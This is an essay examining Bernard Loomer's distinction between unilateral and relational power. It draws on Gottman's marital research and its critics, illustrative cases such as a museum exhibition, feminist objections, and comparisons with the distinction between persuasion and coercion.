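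The finding was about husbands partly because wives usually raised problems and suggested solutions, according to the University of Washington's *Husbands' willingness to be influenced by wife, share power are key predictors* (1998). The researchers also saw little sign of wives refusing to listen.

The researchers had also expected active listening to help. In this technique, one partner paraphrases the other's concerns, but it did not predict success. That result fits Loomer's view, since a husband can paraphrase his wife perfectly without changing his mind about anything. But the couples seldom used the technique, so the study had little chance of detecting a benefit. Howard Markman, a psychologist at the University of Denver, told the Los Angeles Times that therapists teach active listening to interrupt destructive patterns, and that it does not matter whether happy couples use it.

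Markman also co-wrote *Structural flaws in the bridge from basic research on marriage to interventions* (Stanley and colleagues, 2000), which criticized Gottman's team for not selecting couples at random, not controlling for initial differences, and drawing causal conclusions from correlations. A failing marriage might cause a husband to stop listening, rather than the other way round.

Stanley and colleagues also questioned how the study labelled behaviour, which matters a good deal for Loomer's argument. According to the Los Angeles Times, the husbands who rejected influence met complaints with stonewalling, contempt and belligerence. Contempt may wreck a marriage simply because it hurts. A husband who was always kind but never changed his mind would be just as closed to influence, and the finding is little evidence about him.

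The 83% figure is less impressive than it looks. *Shooting down b.s. claims about divorce predictions*, a statistician's article in Good Authority, quotes the journalist Laurie Abraham, who pointed out that the analysis used tapes of 57 couples and that Gottman built his equation after he knew which of them had divorced. An equation built this way will fit partly by luck, and the only way to find out how much is to test it on new couples.

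Abraham also worked through an example in which 160 of 1,000 couples divorce. Because Gottman had not published the error rates, she assumed that the formula is wrong about 20% of the couples who divorce and 20% of those who stay together. It correctly picks out 128 of the 160 who divorce, but also picks out 168 of the 840 who stay together, so only 128 of the 296 couples it picks, or 43%, divorce. Such a formula would still be informative, since only 16% of all the couples divorce. But it would be right about 80% of the couples, while predicting that all 1,000 would stay together would be right about 84%.

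The Gottman Institute's *Research FAQ* replies that six of Gottman's seven prediction studies began with a hypothesis about which factors lead to divorce. Choosing the factors beforehand is better than searching for them afterwards, but it does not address Abraham's objection that each paper fitted a new equation after the outcomes were known.

A study of different couples did not replicate the finding about influence. Kim, Capaldi and Crosby (2007), in *Generalizability of Gottman and Colleagues' Affective Process Models of Couples' Relationship Outcomes*, observed 85 married or cohabiting couples from at-risk backgrounds, aged about 21, and followed up about two and a half years later. Men's rejection of their partners' influence did not predict whether the couples were still together. These couples differed from Gottman's newlyweds, and the follow-up was shorter, so the original result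 could still hold for people like those he studied, but it does not hold for couples in general.

The trouble extends beyond this finding. Early observational studies identified behaviours that distinguish happy couples from unhappy ones, as Williamson (2025) recounts in *Current theories and epistemologies of couple communication center White American modes*. Predicting what happens to couples later has proved harder. Bradbury and Karney, in *Understanding and Altering the Longitudinal Course of Intimate Partnerships*, call the evidence linking communication to how relationships turn out "weak and counterintuitive".

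Gottman's and Kim's teams both tracked whether couples stayed together and how satisfied they were. Neither outcome measures how much influence a husband had on his wife, so Gottman's claim that receptive men become influential remains a plausible guess. Loomer's main argument does not depend on that claim, because if the father needed strength to hear his daughter out, that is true even if she never listened to him afterwards.

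## Power as the ability to sustain a mutual relationship

A sergeant takes orders from a captain and gives orders to privates. He influences some people and others influence him, so he meets Loomer's short definition of relational power, even if he never changes the captain's mind and the privates never change his.

Loomer's final definition excludes the sergeant. It defines power as the capacity to sustain a mutually internal relationship, in which each person helps to make the other who they are. Loomer says that power is "neither the capacity to produce nor to undergo an effect", which is a little misleading, because people in such a relationship still produce and undergo effects all the time. He meant that these effects must belong to one relationship, and that nobody can cleanly separate one person's share from the other's. His example is an actor and an audience, who partly create each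 other.

Loomer also uses "sustain" in a special sense, to mean making a persistent effort to keep the relationship internal without managing or controlling it. A couple who have stayed married for forty years by never discussing anything important have not sustained their marriage in this sense.

### What relationships contribute to a person

Loomer illustrated how much of a person's life comes from others by quoting the baseball manager Casey Stengel, who said after winning another championship that he could hardly have done it without the players. Kopas made the stronger claim that people become larger selves by forming relationships, rather than developing a self first and forming relationships afterward. She added that the influences people reject also shape them, much as empty space gives character to a sculpture.

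Loomer extended this to what a person could become. He argued that a man has no possibilities as a husband before he marries, because the kind of husband he can be depends on the particular woman he marries and on what the two of them do together. He rejected the traditional view that a person's possibilities are already inside them, as an acorn already contains everything that the oak will be.

This could mean that relationships create new possibilities, or only that they reveal ones that already existed. Loomer held the first view, but it is hard to see what evidence would show which view is right. His practical conclusions depend only on the weaker claim that nobody could have listed these possibilities beforehand.

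Loomer gave a similar account of freedom, which he thought people owe partly to others. Someone who learned to read and argue in a state school may later use both skills against the state. He wrote that people are related in order to be free, and free in order to be more fully related. He granted in a note that relationships have inertia and can come to restrict freedom.

### A project that changes as two people respond

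Ruth, a historian at a town museum, is planning an exhibition about the old cotton mill with Sam, who designs the displays. She tells Sam that she wants to explain how the looms worked, and admits that she has no idea how to get visitors to read about gears. Sam says that his grandmother, who wove there for thirty years, told him about the noise and how the weavers learned to lip-read because they couldn't hear each other, but never mentioned a machine.

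Ruth had never thought of the noise as a subject. She goes back to the mill's records and finds a manager complaining that moving the talkative weavers apart had made no difference. She shows this to Sam, who had been planning to play a quiet recording of looms for atmosphere. He now thinks that would be a mistake and suggests a very loud room where a retired weaver teaches visitors to lip-read a few phrases. Ruth likes this so much that she asks several retired weavers what else the exhibition should include.

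Sam and Ruth influence each other in turn, as Loomer's account of events requires. Sam's story led Ruth to find the manager's complaint, so when he responds to the complaint, his influence on her comes back to him in a changed form.

Loomer also said that someone making a claim on another person should leave that person free to contribute as much as possible. Ruth did this by saying what she wanted and where she was stuck. If she had handed Sam twelve finished panels and asked for frames, her request would have been just as clear, but he could have contributed only frames. Loomer said that someone receiving a claim should help the other person enter further into the relationship. Sam took Ruth's interest in the mill seriously enough to tell her something that complicated it, whereas polite agreement would have given her nothing to work with.

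Loomer thought that this kind of exchange includes justice and goes beyond it. In his view, people get some portion of justice simply by making a claim and having it acknowledged. That is too generous, because if the museum owes Sam two months' pay, it still owes him that money however attentively its director listens. The claim that the exchange goes beyond justice is more convincing, since no contract could have required Sam to talk about his grandmother, and both he and Ruth gave more than either could fairly have demanded.

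### Bargains, compromises and divided labour

Ruth and Sam could have worked together in other ways. She could have written the text while he built the cases. She wanted twelve panels and he wanted none, so they could have settled on six, or he could have accepted all twelve in return for her support for his lighting budget. Both would have benefited from any of these arrangements. Loomer called this kind of mutuality external, because both people can come out of it wanting what they wanted before.

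In a bargain, the result depends on what Ruth and Sam each want from the exhibition, but what they want doesn't change. In an internal relationship, what Ruth wants changes, depending on what she wanted before and what Sam has said. What Sam wants then changes too, depending on what Sam wanted before and what Ruth wants now, and so on for as long as they keep responding to each other.

Even a settlement that fully satisfies both sides can be external. In *Constructive Conflict* (1925), fifty years before Loomer's lecture, the management theorist Mary Parker Follett argued that many conflicts in organisations could be settled by integrating what both sides want. If Ruth wants quiet for reading and Sam wants loud looms, a soundproof door gives them both what they want. The door is better than a compromise in which both put up with moderately loud looms, but it need not change what either of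 them cares about.

Intimate relationships can be external too. Loomer gave an example, which he admitted was oversimplified, of a woman who thinks a man doesn't care about her unless he asks about her feelings, and a man who thinks she should tell him without being asked. Both expectations are reasonable, but each person judges the other by their own idea of concern. Their relationship becomes internal once they both ask about each other's feelings and volunteer their own.

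The boundary is not sharp. People who bargain with each other every year may gradually come to care about each other's problems. It is also fine to buy bread from someone who remains a stranger.

### The emergent good and the limits of control

The lip-reading room is an emergent good, since neither Ruth nor Sam had it in mind when they started. Loomer claimed that trying to control such a process either blocks it or keeps the relationship at its existing level of value. If Ruth had insisted from the start that the exhibition be about machinery, she could at best have hoped for a better exhibition about machinery.

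Wieman, the theologian who had won the Chicago faculty over to Whitehead, had long argued for something similar, which he called creative interchange. Shaw (1989), in *The Moral Stance of Theism Without the Transcendent God*, explains that it begins when someone expresses a personal view candidly, without trying to impress or manipulate the listener. The listener hears it without reading her own feelings into it and adds it, perhaps with changes, to her own way of seeing things. She can then notice and value more than before. Wieman thought habit makes people miss most of what is around them, a "waste of experience", and that they cannot aim at a good they cannot yet appreciate.

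He therefore distinguished created good, which includes the beliefs, habits and institutions that people already have, from creative good, the process that produced them. He wanted people to commit themselves to the process, even when it meant giving up something that had once served them well.

Loomer overstated the case against control if he meant that every restriction makes the result worse. An opening date and a small budget may have helped Ruth and Sam finish, and perhaps think. But Loomer also wrote that the aim is to provide the right conditions, which people can do deliberately. Cobb, in *Henry Nelson Wieman*, compares this to farming. A farmer cannot make crops grow, but can help provide conditions in which they do. In practice, setting conditions can be close to choosing the result. If Ruth had invited only weavers who loved the mill, she would have decided much of what the exhibition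 could become.

### Are the two kinds of power stages of one process?

In *Persuasive Power and Pastoral Care*, the pastoral theologian Robert Kinast, who spoke on the same panel as Kopas, doubted that Loomer's two kinds of power are alternatives. He pointed out that relational power includes the ability to produce effects, and concluded that it contains unilateral power. He thought the two usually come one after the other.

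Kinast's example was a pastoral conversation. A man comes to a minister and tells her what has happened to him. At first he wants to affect her. He may take little notice of her, and may even compete with her for control of the conversation. She exercises relational power by taking in what he says. If things go well, they slowly build a mutual relationship, though either of them may slip back into trying to control it. Kinast thought that only a third kind of power gives them the strength to keep going. He called it persuasive power and identified it with God's grace.

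Kinast's first argument treats producing any effect as unilateral power. Loomer invited this mistake by sometimes describing the traditional conception that way, but his fuller definition also requires those who use unilateral power to stay as unaffected as they can. A man who talks about his troubles because he hopes for help wants the minister's answer to affect him. When people influence each other in turns, someone has to go first, and going first does not make the man's power unilateral.

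Kinast was still right that many relationships start out lopsided. A minister who demanded full mutuality at the first meeting would turn away the people who most needed her. Kopas similarly observed that mutuality is never perfectly balanced.

The argument for a third power shows that Loomer's account is incomplete. It defines power as the ability to sustain a relationship but doesn't explain where people get that ability. Loomer ended his lecture with faith in a relational God, but he was less confident than Kinast that relational power would prevail. A reader who doesn't share their faith can look to other relationships for the answer. In *Marriage Covenant & Process*, Cobb (2005) argued that a married couple cut off from a wider community often cannot bear the strain, and that marriages work better when friends, relatives or a congregation support them. If so, people draw the strength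 to sustain one relationship from others, and no third kind of power is needed, though this doesn't explain where the community gets its strength.

### How can anyone judge a good that nobody stated?

Anyone could check whether Helen had built the school she promised, but an emergent good is harder to check. If Sam comes to think the exhibition is going badly, he has no agreed standard to appeal to, and neither do the trustees who paid for it.

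Loomer expected some people to find relational power too undirected to trust, and answered that they had missed the point about how creative relationships are. That does not help Sam. Wieman had a better answer, which is that people can describe and study the process in advance even though they cannot predict its result. Wieman, in *Co-operative Functions of Science and Religion*, divided it into four parts:

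1. Each side becomes aware of the other's needs and interests.
2. Each makes the other's needs and interests part of its own, after suitable changes.
3. They cooperate on what they now share, while each becomes more of an individual.
4. Their activities come to support one another in a lasting way, and the good that results keeps growing and takes in everyone's lives.

He compared this to medicine, which cannot itself produce health but can discover the conditions in which the body recovers. Sam could use the list well before the opening. He could say, for example, that Ruth used to ask what he needed and has stopped.

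The list has a weakness, since two fraudsters planning a swindle could satisfy its first three parts. Wieman's fourth part requires a good "encompassing the lives of all", which excludes the swindle only if "all" includes the victims. Mesle proposed that a relationship is good when it has a kind of beauty, in which contrasting parts enrich the whole and the whole enriches each of them. People can apply this standard to the result as well, so Sam could also complain that the exhibition has done well at his expense, but that complaint too depends on whom people count as part of the whole.

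A harder problem is that the process changes the people who judge it. Cobb notes that growing up often leads people to ways of life that they find deeply rewarding but that would not have attracted them beforehand, and many parents would agree. But people who drift into heavy drinking may also come to value a life that would once have horrified them. According to Cobb, Wieman did not favour change for its own sake, and he accepted that an unfamiliar way of life might be destructive. He advised people to trust the process that had produced good things in the past. To follow that advice, they must already know which things were good, so they cannot leave every standard open to change. It would also help to ask people outside the relationship to judge it, and to ask the members at several points along the way.

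Some obligations should also hold no matter what emerges. Suppose Ruth has promised an old weaver never to display her letters, which would greatly improve the exhibition. Cobb raises this kind of conflict as an objection to Wieman, since many philosophers hold that people should keep promises whatever the consequences. He suggests that the objection may rarely matter in practice, because keeping promises protects the trust that creative interchange needs. But if the weaver has died and nobody else knows about the promise, many people would still think it wrong to break it, even though doing so would damage no one's trust.

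The sensible response is to fix a few limits beforehand and leave the rest open. Ruth and Sam can agree to keep promises, pay people properly and stay within the budget without deciding what the exhibition will be about. Loomer would have to give up his claim that the true good is always emergent, but he could keep most of what made it attractive.

People also need to know what to look for. Livezey (1988), in *Women, Power, and Politics*, criticised Loomer for writing that a theology of relations could learn from liberation theologies "without being committed to specific analyses of racism, sexism, or economic functioning". She thought any such theology needs those analyses to serve the struggle for justice. If the museum pays its women less than its men for the same work, Ruth and Sam could collaborate happily for years without finding out.

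### When a relationship should end

Loomer wrote that people who practise relational power commit themselves to the relational "us" and not to one another. This is alarming to anyone who has been told to put up with mistreatment for the sake of the family or the firm. He added that the relationship exists only in its members, should not absorb them, and aims for all of them to grow, so nobody has to suffer for an "us" that is separate from its members. But a firm's other partners may do very well while one of them wears herself out, and they may sincerely describe this as good for "us". The aim that all members grow protects her only if somebody checks how she is doing.

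Loomer admired people who keep a relationship going when the other person becomes indifferent, and he observed that a marriage may grow deeper after an infidelity. That may be true of some marriages, but believing it could also keep someone in a terrible one. Loomer did not say when to stop trying.

Cobb was clearer that some relationships should end. He took from Whitehead the idea that every moment brings some new possibility, so no past decision can define a person permanently. He used this idea to support a woman's decision to leave an "oppressive and destructive" relationship. He valued commitment just as much, and thought that people who avoid it gain only an absence of obstacles. But he didn't explain how to tell a destructive marriage from a difficult one.

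Loomer's definition suggests that a marriage has stopped being mutually internal if the wife's claims make no difference to her husband, month after month, or if she has learned not to make any. She may also have become smaller in Loomer's sense, with fewer friends and fewer opinions that she dares to express. Mesle warned that when people reveal their feelings to someone, that person may use those feelings against them. If her husband does this repeatedly, her openness mainly helps him control her, and by staying open she sustains his unilateral power. Leaving him is then not a failure of relational power. If he is violent, she doesn't need to wait for a pattern before she leaves.

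Some relationships only need to become external. Divorced parents may do much better with a fixed timetable than with another attempt to understand each other, and Ruth and Sam could finish the exhibition by dividing the work. On Loomer's view of the self, leaving a relationship stops it from contributing more to a person but cannot undo what it has already contributed.

Livezey proposed that human rights should protect the abilities people need to start, preserve and transform relationships. Those rights should include a right to leave, partly because it helps people transform the relationships they stay in. A wife who cannot leave has to rely on her husband's goodwill when she asks him to change, as many wives had to for much of history.

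## Size, suffering and inequality between partners

Two people who are equally free to leave a relationship can still be very unequal within it. One may be more patient, or quicker to notice that something is wrong. Loomer thought every relationship contains inequalities like these. He compared people by their size, the measure of worth that his case for receptivity depended on.

### What size measures

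Loomer had explained the idea in his essay "S-I-Z-E" in 1974, the year before the lecture. His former student Epperly quotes the definition in *Bernard Loomer on Spiritual Stature*. It begins with "the stature of a person's soul, the range and depth of his love", and also includes how much of life people can take in while keeping their integrity, how many different outlooks they can entertain without becoming defensive, and how strongly they encourage others to become freer and more distinctive.

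In the lecture, Loomer made size depend mainly on the range and intensity of the internal relationships a person can help create and sustain. He thought it was greatest where people hold together the sharpest contrasts that are still compatible. Suppose Tom's two oldest friends are a soldier and a pacifist. He could avoid the subject of war, or agree with whichever friend he is talking to, but neither would require any size. He would contradict himself if he believed both that war is always wrong and that it is sometimes a duty. But he may learn from both friends and come to the consistent view that fighting is sometimes a duty and that those who do it still do something terrible.

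Loomer added some narrower tests, such as how much of another person's freedom someone can absorb, especially when the other uses it to refuse or withdraw. A farmer who wanted his son to take over the farm passes this test if he stays curious about the son's life as a trombonist. Another test is how far someone enables others to become as large as they can. A cello teacher does well if her pupils come to play better than she does. Loomer also thought a large person loves others because of what they are, and not merely in spite of it.

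These tests can give conflicting results. The cello teacher may dislike all music written after 1900, while a cosmopolitan diplomat may never have helped anyone to grow. Loomer did not say how to weigh the tests against each other, so it is often impossible to say which of two people is larger.

He also came close to making relational power superior by definition. Livezey noted that in his account power is synonymous with size. If so, to claim that relational power requires greater size than unilateral power is to say little more than that it requires more relational power, so he needed a separate reason to value size.

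One reason Loomer gave for preferring largeness was that science and technology had created problems too complex for small people to handle. That is plausible where very different groups have to cooperate, though a narrow specialist may be the one who invents a vaccine. Loomer could also take this preference too far. The Whitehead Encyclopedia quotes him as writing of anything small, "I am not interested in whether it is true". The arsenic in Helen's village well is a small fact in this sense, but it matters more to the villagers than most large ideas.

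### Two kinds of unfairness

Loomer thought people could reduce some crippling inequalities, but inequality itself would never disappear. He also thought inequality had uses, since leadership and the division of labour depend on people having different abilities. In his view, people all depend equally on the relationships that make them who they are.

He concluded that people can only choose "between two forms of unfairness". Under unilateral power, the stronger control the weaker and take more than their share. Under relational power, the larger have to suffer more to keep relationships going.

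Suppose Grace wrongly believes that her sister Nell cheated her out of their mother's house. Nell phones every Sunday, listens to the accusation again, and tries to understand why Grace has always felt second best. If Nell were as cold as Grace, they would stop speaking. Grace cannot yet listen this way, so the strain falls on Nell, who can bear it.

Nell may also feel the quarrel more deeply. Breitmayer (1987), in *Process Theodicy*, compares Loomer with another process theologian, David Ray Griffin, who suggested that four capacities necessarily rise together: to enjoy what is good, to suffer, to determine oneself, and to influence others for good or ill. Griffin was comparing people with simpler things such as molecules, and he admitted that the idea was speculative. Applying it to two sisters is even more speculative, but the idea would explain why Loomer expected size to bring suffering.

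An important difference between the two kinds of unfairness is that nobody asks the weaker party in a unilateral relationship whether they accept the burden, whereas Nell can stop phoning. But Nell's willingness to bear it may make things worse. If she does all the work, Grace never has to change. Grace then keeps affecting Nell while staying much the same herself, which is how unilateral power works. Nell can keep offering a mutual relationship, but however large she is, she cannot sustain one alone.

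Loomer's contrast also depends on the two burdens falling on different people, but someone can be large and have very little ordinary power. A live-in maid who absorbs her employer's moods may be the larger of the two. She already has less money and less freedom, and under Loomer's principle she should also do more of the suffering.

One of his own examples, antisemitism, has this problem. He described it as an attitude of the weaker against the stronger. Persecutors of Jews have usually had far more force, so his description makes sense only if "stronger" means larger in spirit. Jews who were larger in spirit but had less force would suffer both kinds of unfairness at once.

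### The suffering servant

Loomer's main example of size is the suffering servant, a figure in the Book of Isaiah whom Christians have traditionally identified with Jesus. He noted that the servant can stand for one person or a whole people. Some interpreters think the servant makes no claims and passively accepts whatever cruel people do. Loomer thought this passivity was only the reverse side of unilateral power, since one party still does all the acting and the other only receives.

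Loomer's servant takes in hatred and responds with love. Love and hatred are incompatible, but the servant has enough size to hold both within one life, which Loomer said turns the contradiction into a compatible contrast. He thought that responding this way takes more strength than hating. Without that strength, the servant would "crack psychologically" or break off the relationship and go back to unilateral power. This is why Loomer put Jesus at the bottom of the hierarchy of unilateral power but at the top of relational life. He called the cross the symbol of what a person must endure to sustain an internal relationship.

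Nell does something similar on a small scale. She knows that Grace hates her, doesn't pretend otherwise, and goes on loving her. But this reconciles love and hatred only in Nell, and Grace hates her as much as before. Loomer was too quick to infer a change in the relationship from a change in the servant.

He also overlooked that a person might withdraw instead of cracking or returning to unilateral power. Nell could stop phoning, send a card each Christmas and wish her sister well. She would not be trying to control Grace, and she might go longer without cracking.

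The theologian Joseph Bracken, who spoke on the panel of Kopas and colleagues, used Loomer's idea to explain how a God who suffers can still have power. He borrowed the German theologian Jürgen Moltmann's distinction between passive and active suffering. A God who suffered passively could not help creatures cope with evil, but one who suffers actively works among them to turn the long-term effects of an evil act into something good. Bracken argued that Loomer had shown active suffering to be a legitimate exercise of power, though very different from the power to carry through a project.

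Bracken did not discuss the servant, but his distinction helps with the weakness in Loomer's account because it makes the value of suffering depend on what the sufferer is doing about the evil. A nurse who sits up all night with a frightened patient suffers actively. So does Nell if her calls slowly make it easier for Grace to talk. If nothing has changed after ten years, Nell has much less reason to think her suffering is doing any good.

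However, what suits God may not suit Nell. Bracken's God is a community of three persons who continually sustain one another, while Nell is alone with the telephone and may wear out.

### Feminist uses and doubts

Some of the theologians who made the most use of these ideas studied with Loomer. Epperly recalls that Rita Nakashima Brock, Catherine Keller and Rebecca Parker were in Loomer's advanced seminar on Whitehead in the spring of 1978. According to Livezey, Loomer set the terms on which feminist process theologians redefined power to include receptivity.

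The view of the self behind Loomer's account appealed to feminists at least as much. Suchocki (1985), in *Weaving the World*, explained it through her mother's death. She found that "I loved my mother" sounded wrong, because the love had not ended. It had become part of who she was and now deepened her love for her brothers and children. Penelope Washbourn, whose work Livezey describes, compared creativity to giving birth instead of the usual potter shaping clay. Birth is a better image for what Loomer called an emergent good, because a mother contributes a great deal to her child but does not design it.

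Other feminists doubted that more relationship is always better for women. Frankenberry (1993), in *Classical Theism, Panentheism, and Pantheism*, said that feminist theologians overused the word "relations" and asked what kind of relations they meant. She pointed out that women had historically suffered more from "repressive unity" than from fragmented lives, and that feudal and totalitarian societies had also described themselves as organic wholes. She cited Keller's warning that the web of relationships has long been a trap for women, and asked whether most women were not already too empathetic.

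Suchocki reported a related objection from feminists, that traditional theology defined sin as pride and sensuousness, which did not match women's experience of sin and hindered their development. This objection applies to Loomer, who had followed Niebuhr in warning that people claim too much for themselves. The warning is good advice for a domineering husband, but a wife who has spent twenty years asking for nothing has the opposite fault, and telling her to absorb more of other people's feelings will make it worse.

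Loomer's definition of size can allow for this, because it requires people to keep their integrity as well as take others in. The wife could grow by learning to say no. But Loomer spent much more of the lecture on people who fear influence than on people who have had too much of it.

Livezey thought feminist process theologians had written well about bodies, intimacy and personal relationships, but she called their discussion "basically apolitical" because it gave no criteria for a public struggle for justice. She blamed this largely on process theology itself, including Loomer's willingness to leave out specific analyses of racism and sexism.

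Loomer understandably left them out. He probably wanted his theory to apply to marriages, strikes and foreign policy without depending on one disputed account of how wages work.

Livezey found a remedy in Whitehead, who used "assemblage" for a survey of society that weighs facts, theories, alternatives and ideals together. She wanted the survey to start from an actual case of injustice. Ruth and Sam would then begin with the museum's payroll, which is better than relying on unequal pay to come up in conversation.

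### Abuse and the praise of suffering

Ideals of suffering love are most dangerous to people who live with someone violent. Parker, who had been in Loomer's seminar, became one of the best-known critics of such ideals. In their 1989 essay "For God So Loved the World?", she and Joanne Carlson Brown argued that a religion that teaches that Jesus saved the world by suffering also teaches abuse victims to accept their own suffering. They mainly criticized the traditional doctrine of atonement, but Loomer had also made the cross his symbol and put the servant at the top of his scale.

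Drawing on her work on sexual and family violence, Livezey wrote that violence damages people's bodies and spirits together, along with their relationships and their capacities to think, speak and act. A person needs these capacities to have size. Loomer held that brokenness can open people to greater depths, though he granted that evil does not always lead to good. If Livezey is right, a beaten woman is much more likely to lose size than to gain it.

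Loomer had a partial answer. He did not admire "doormats", and he insisted that people who practise relational power keep their own identity. He also wrote that they make the largest claims on life, for others as well as for themselves. So a wife who silently submits to her husband is not a suffering servant in his sense.

But these conditions do not protect her well enough. She cannot know beforehand whether her identity will survive the marriage, and on Loomer's account she may learn that she lacked the necessary size only when she breaks down. Loomer also measured size partly by how much indifference, refusal and estrangement a person can absorb, and he treated breaking off the relationship as a return to unilateral power. A woman who believed this could easily conclude that staying with a violent husband would make her a larger person than leaving him.

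By Loomer's other tests, however, a wife may show greater size by leaving a violent husband. One test is the range of a person's relationships, and violent husbands often cut their wives off from friends and family. Another is helping others to grow, and a husband whose wife will put up with anything has little reason to grow. Loomer could have met the criticism fairly well by ranking these tests above the capacity to absorb hostility, but he never ranked them.

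Absorbing hostility makes more sense for people who can protect themselves. When a fourteen-year-old girl screams at her father, he can listen calmly because she is unlikely to do him serious harm, he can end the conversation when he likes, and she will probably grow out of it. He is stronger in the ordinary sense as well as larger in Loomer's sense. The principle that the larger should carry the greater burden is reasonable for him, but it is cruel when applied to someone who is larger in spirit and cannot get away.

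### When size is not goodness

Loomer's late essay "The Size of God" makes it hard to keep treating greater size as always good, as we have so far. The essay appeared in 1987, two years after his death, in a book of the same name.

Breitmayer reproduces the fourteen propositions in which Loomer summarized the essay. Loomer began from the idea that the world people can experience is the only reality accessible to them, so God must be either a part of that world or the whole of it. Wieman had identified God with a part, the process that creates good, but Loomer identified God with the whole. He argued that everything concrete in the world is ambiguous, meaning a mixture of good and evil, so God must be ambiguous too. A purely good God would be an abstraction that people form by mentally removing the evil from a reality that always contains some. Loomer concluded that an ambiguous God has greater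 stature than an unambiguous one.

That conclusion follows easily if stature means including more, but it does not show that including more is better. Loomer recognized this, holding that the world struggles toward greater stature, not toward perfection. In a 2018 article for the bulletin of the North American Paul Tillich Society, Demian Wheeler quotes him as saying that this movement may take the form of an urge toward greater good or of a "passion for greater evil".

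Signs of this view had appeared in the lecture, where Loomer said that the passion behind people's virtues can also carry those virtues to excess, and that every advance makes greater destruction possible. But he also called size the most basic criterion for judging value. If something can grow in stature by becoming more evil, size cannot be that criterion.

Imagine a party leader who unites landowners with farm workers and believers with atheists. He listens to them all and changes his plans in response, and his followers become braver and more capable. Together they drive a minority out of the country. The leader has sustained wide and intense relationships full of contrast. He fails badly only if he should also have cared about the freedom and growth of the people he expelled.

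In "S-I-Z-E", Loomer included love and concern for others' freedom in the definition of size. The leader is then small if everyone's freedom counts, but anyone who judges him small has already decided that the minority matters, rather than learning it from the idea of size. In "The Size of God", size is closer to how much someone or something can hold together. By that definition the leader may be very large, and knowing his size would not help him decide how to use his power.

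Six writers, including Cobb and Frankenberry, replied to Loomer in the 1987 book. In her later article, Frankenberry explained why process theologians such as Cobb object to identifying God with the whole of nature. They argue that if nature is divine and contains evil as well as good, people have no basis for ranking one value above another. Cobb therefore distinguishes creativity, which is at work in everything, from God, whose character is only good. Loomer had already rejected this distinction in Whitehead's work because he thought it turned God into an abstraction.

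Frankenberry replied that nature is often indifferent to human wishes, whatever anyone believes about God. She regarded ethics as a human achievement that needs no backing from natural law or divine command. Her reply is a good defence of Loomer's view of God, and it fits Wheeler's belief that Loomer did not mean to undermine ethics. But it doesn't justify treating size as the basic measure of value. If people have to supply their own ethics, they must use it to judge whether a particular large person is good.

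Griffin, as Breitmayer describes him, avoids some of this trouble by judging experience by two standards, intensity and harmony. An experience is good so far as it meets both, so it can go wrong by being trivial or by being full of discord. Loomer was always alert to triviality, which is close to what he called smallness. By the standard of harmony, one can also object to the misery of the people the party leader expelled, provided that their experience counts.

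Griffin also thought that the capacity to do harm grows along with the capacity for good. Size is still useful for judging how much is at stake when someone has power. A leader who can understand and move many kinds of people can do far more good or harm than a dull one, so his ability to understand people is a reason to keep the courts and elections that can stop him.

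## How the distinction differs from persuasion versus coercion, and from domination

Some accounts of Loomer would treat a court order that stops a leader as the opposite of relational power, because the court can send the police if he ignores it. Epperly's entry in the Whitehead Encyclopedia, for example, describes relational power as working "by persuasion rather than coercion and manipulation". Epperly also writes that relational power rests on mutuality, which is Loomer's main idea, but he combines this with the distinction between persuasion and coercion, which Loomer kept separate.

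The distinction between unilateral and relational power concerns whether influence goes one way or both ways, whereas persuasion and coercion are means of influence. Loomer's definition allows that unilateral power may be persuasive. His discussion of love also separates the two distinctions. Christian theologians have usually contrasted love with power. Loomer explained this contrast by whose good a person seeks, rather than by whether they persuade or coerce, since power serves one's own interest and love serves the other person's good. He then complained that love of this kind can be as one-sided as power. His extreme example was a divine love that is concerned for others and not at all for itself. Such a love would be unilateral even if it never coerced anybody.

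### A table of means and direction

The process theologian Lewis Ford, in *The Lure of God*, defined coercion as any restriction on the real possibilities that someone would otherwise have. A locked door removes a possibility. A threat leaves all the possibilities in place but attaches such bad consequences to some that nobody would seriously consider them. Ford thought that a promised reward can work in the same way, if people stop judging an option on its merits. Gravity and logic limit people without coercing them. He admitted that the definition cannot be precise, because it depends on which options a person would "ordinarily" have, and people may disagree about that.

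Persuasion changes how someone values the options and leaves the options alone. Both means can occur in both kinds of relationship:

| | Persuasion | Coercion |
|---|---|---|
| One-way | A propagandist changes millions of minds and never reconsiders his own. | A kidnapper locks up a banker until the family pays. |
| Mutual | Ruth and Sam talk each other into an exhibition that neither had planned. | A mother who has listened to her son for years grabs him as he runs into the road. |

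A propagandist may be gentle and believe every word he writes. But if he closes rival newspapers, he restricts what his readers can consider, and by Ford's definition he has started to coerce them.

Aristotle's God is an even purer example of one-way persuasion. Ford notes that Plato and Aristotle both proposed that God acts on the world by persuasion. But nothing affects Aristotle's God. If relational power meant only persuasion, this God would have it, and Hartshorne would have had much less to object to in him.

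The mother at the road is the most debatable entry. When she grabs her son, Leo, only her will counts, so a critic could say that her power over him is one-way. The grab itself is one-way, but we can't tell from a single act whether a relationship is mutual, as we often can with force, because in Loomer's account people influence each other in turn.

Suppose Leo is nine, and he is furious that his mother grabbed him, because he had seen the car and thought he had time to cross. She hears him out, spends the next few weekends teaching him to judge traffic, and then lets him cross the lane to his friend's house alone. They have changed each other through her grab and his complaint. If she never took any notice of his complaints, the same grab would be part of a one-way relationship.

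Tyrants could abuse this argument by describing each order as one moment in a long conversation with their people. That description is believable only if the ruler can point to earlier occasions when people's objections changed what he did, and if people can still object afterwards, which someone who has been executed cannot do.

*Some Reflections on the Moral Reality of Social Power* (2025), by a scholar at Payne Theological Seminary, also makes room for coercion within relational power. It treats compulsion and coercion as part of how people exercise power in relationships, and distinguishes using them from relying on sheer force. The article gives no test for telling such coercion from sheer force, but a reasonable one would be whether the other person can still answer back, as Leo did.

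Describing relational power as persuasive therefore causes two mistakes. Epperly excludes manipulation, so a lying propagandist would not qualify. But a reader who remembers only the part about persuasion will think an honest missionary has relational power if she gives her reasons and lets people refuse, even though she cannot imagine learning anything from them. The same reader will wrongly think that Leo's mother gave up relational power when she grabbed him.

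### Which distinction is more basic?

Process theologians had a good reason to care about persuasion. Ford argued that a God who controls the world is responsible for the evil in it, and process theists deny that God has this control. Their God offers each creature new possibilities, which the creature may or may not take up. Hartshorne's God is also affected by everything that happens. The God of process theology therefore combines persuasion with mutual influence, which probably helps explain why writers also combine them when they describe people.

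Mesle objected that process theologians had repeatedly ranked persuasion above coercion without showing that the division was "genuinely metaphysical". He thought the distinction between unilateral and relational power was more fundamental, because it follows directly from the question of whether things exist independently or are made what they are by their relations. In his view, unilateral power arises out of relational power much as predictable behaviour arises statistically out of unpredictable subatomic events.

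But neither Loomer's distinction nor the one between persuasion and coercion marks a clean division in reality. Loomer's two kinds of power are ideal types, and whether something counts as coercion depends on a comparison, as Ford's definition shows.
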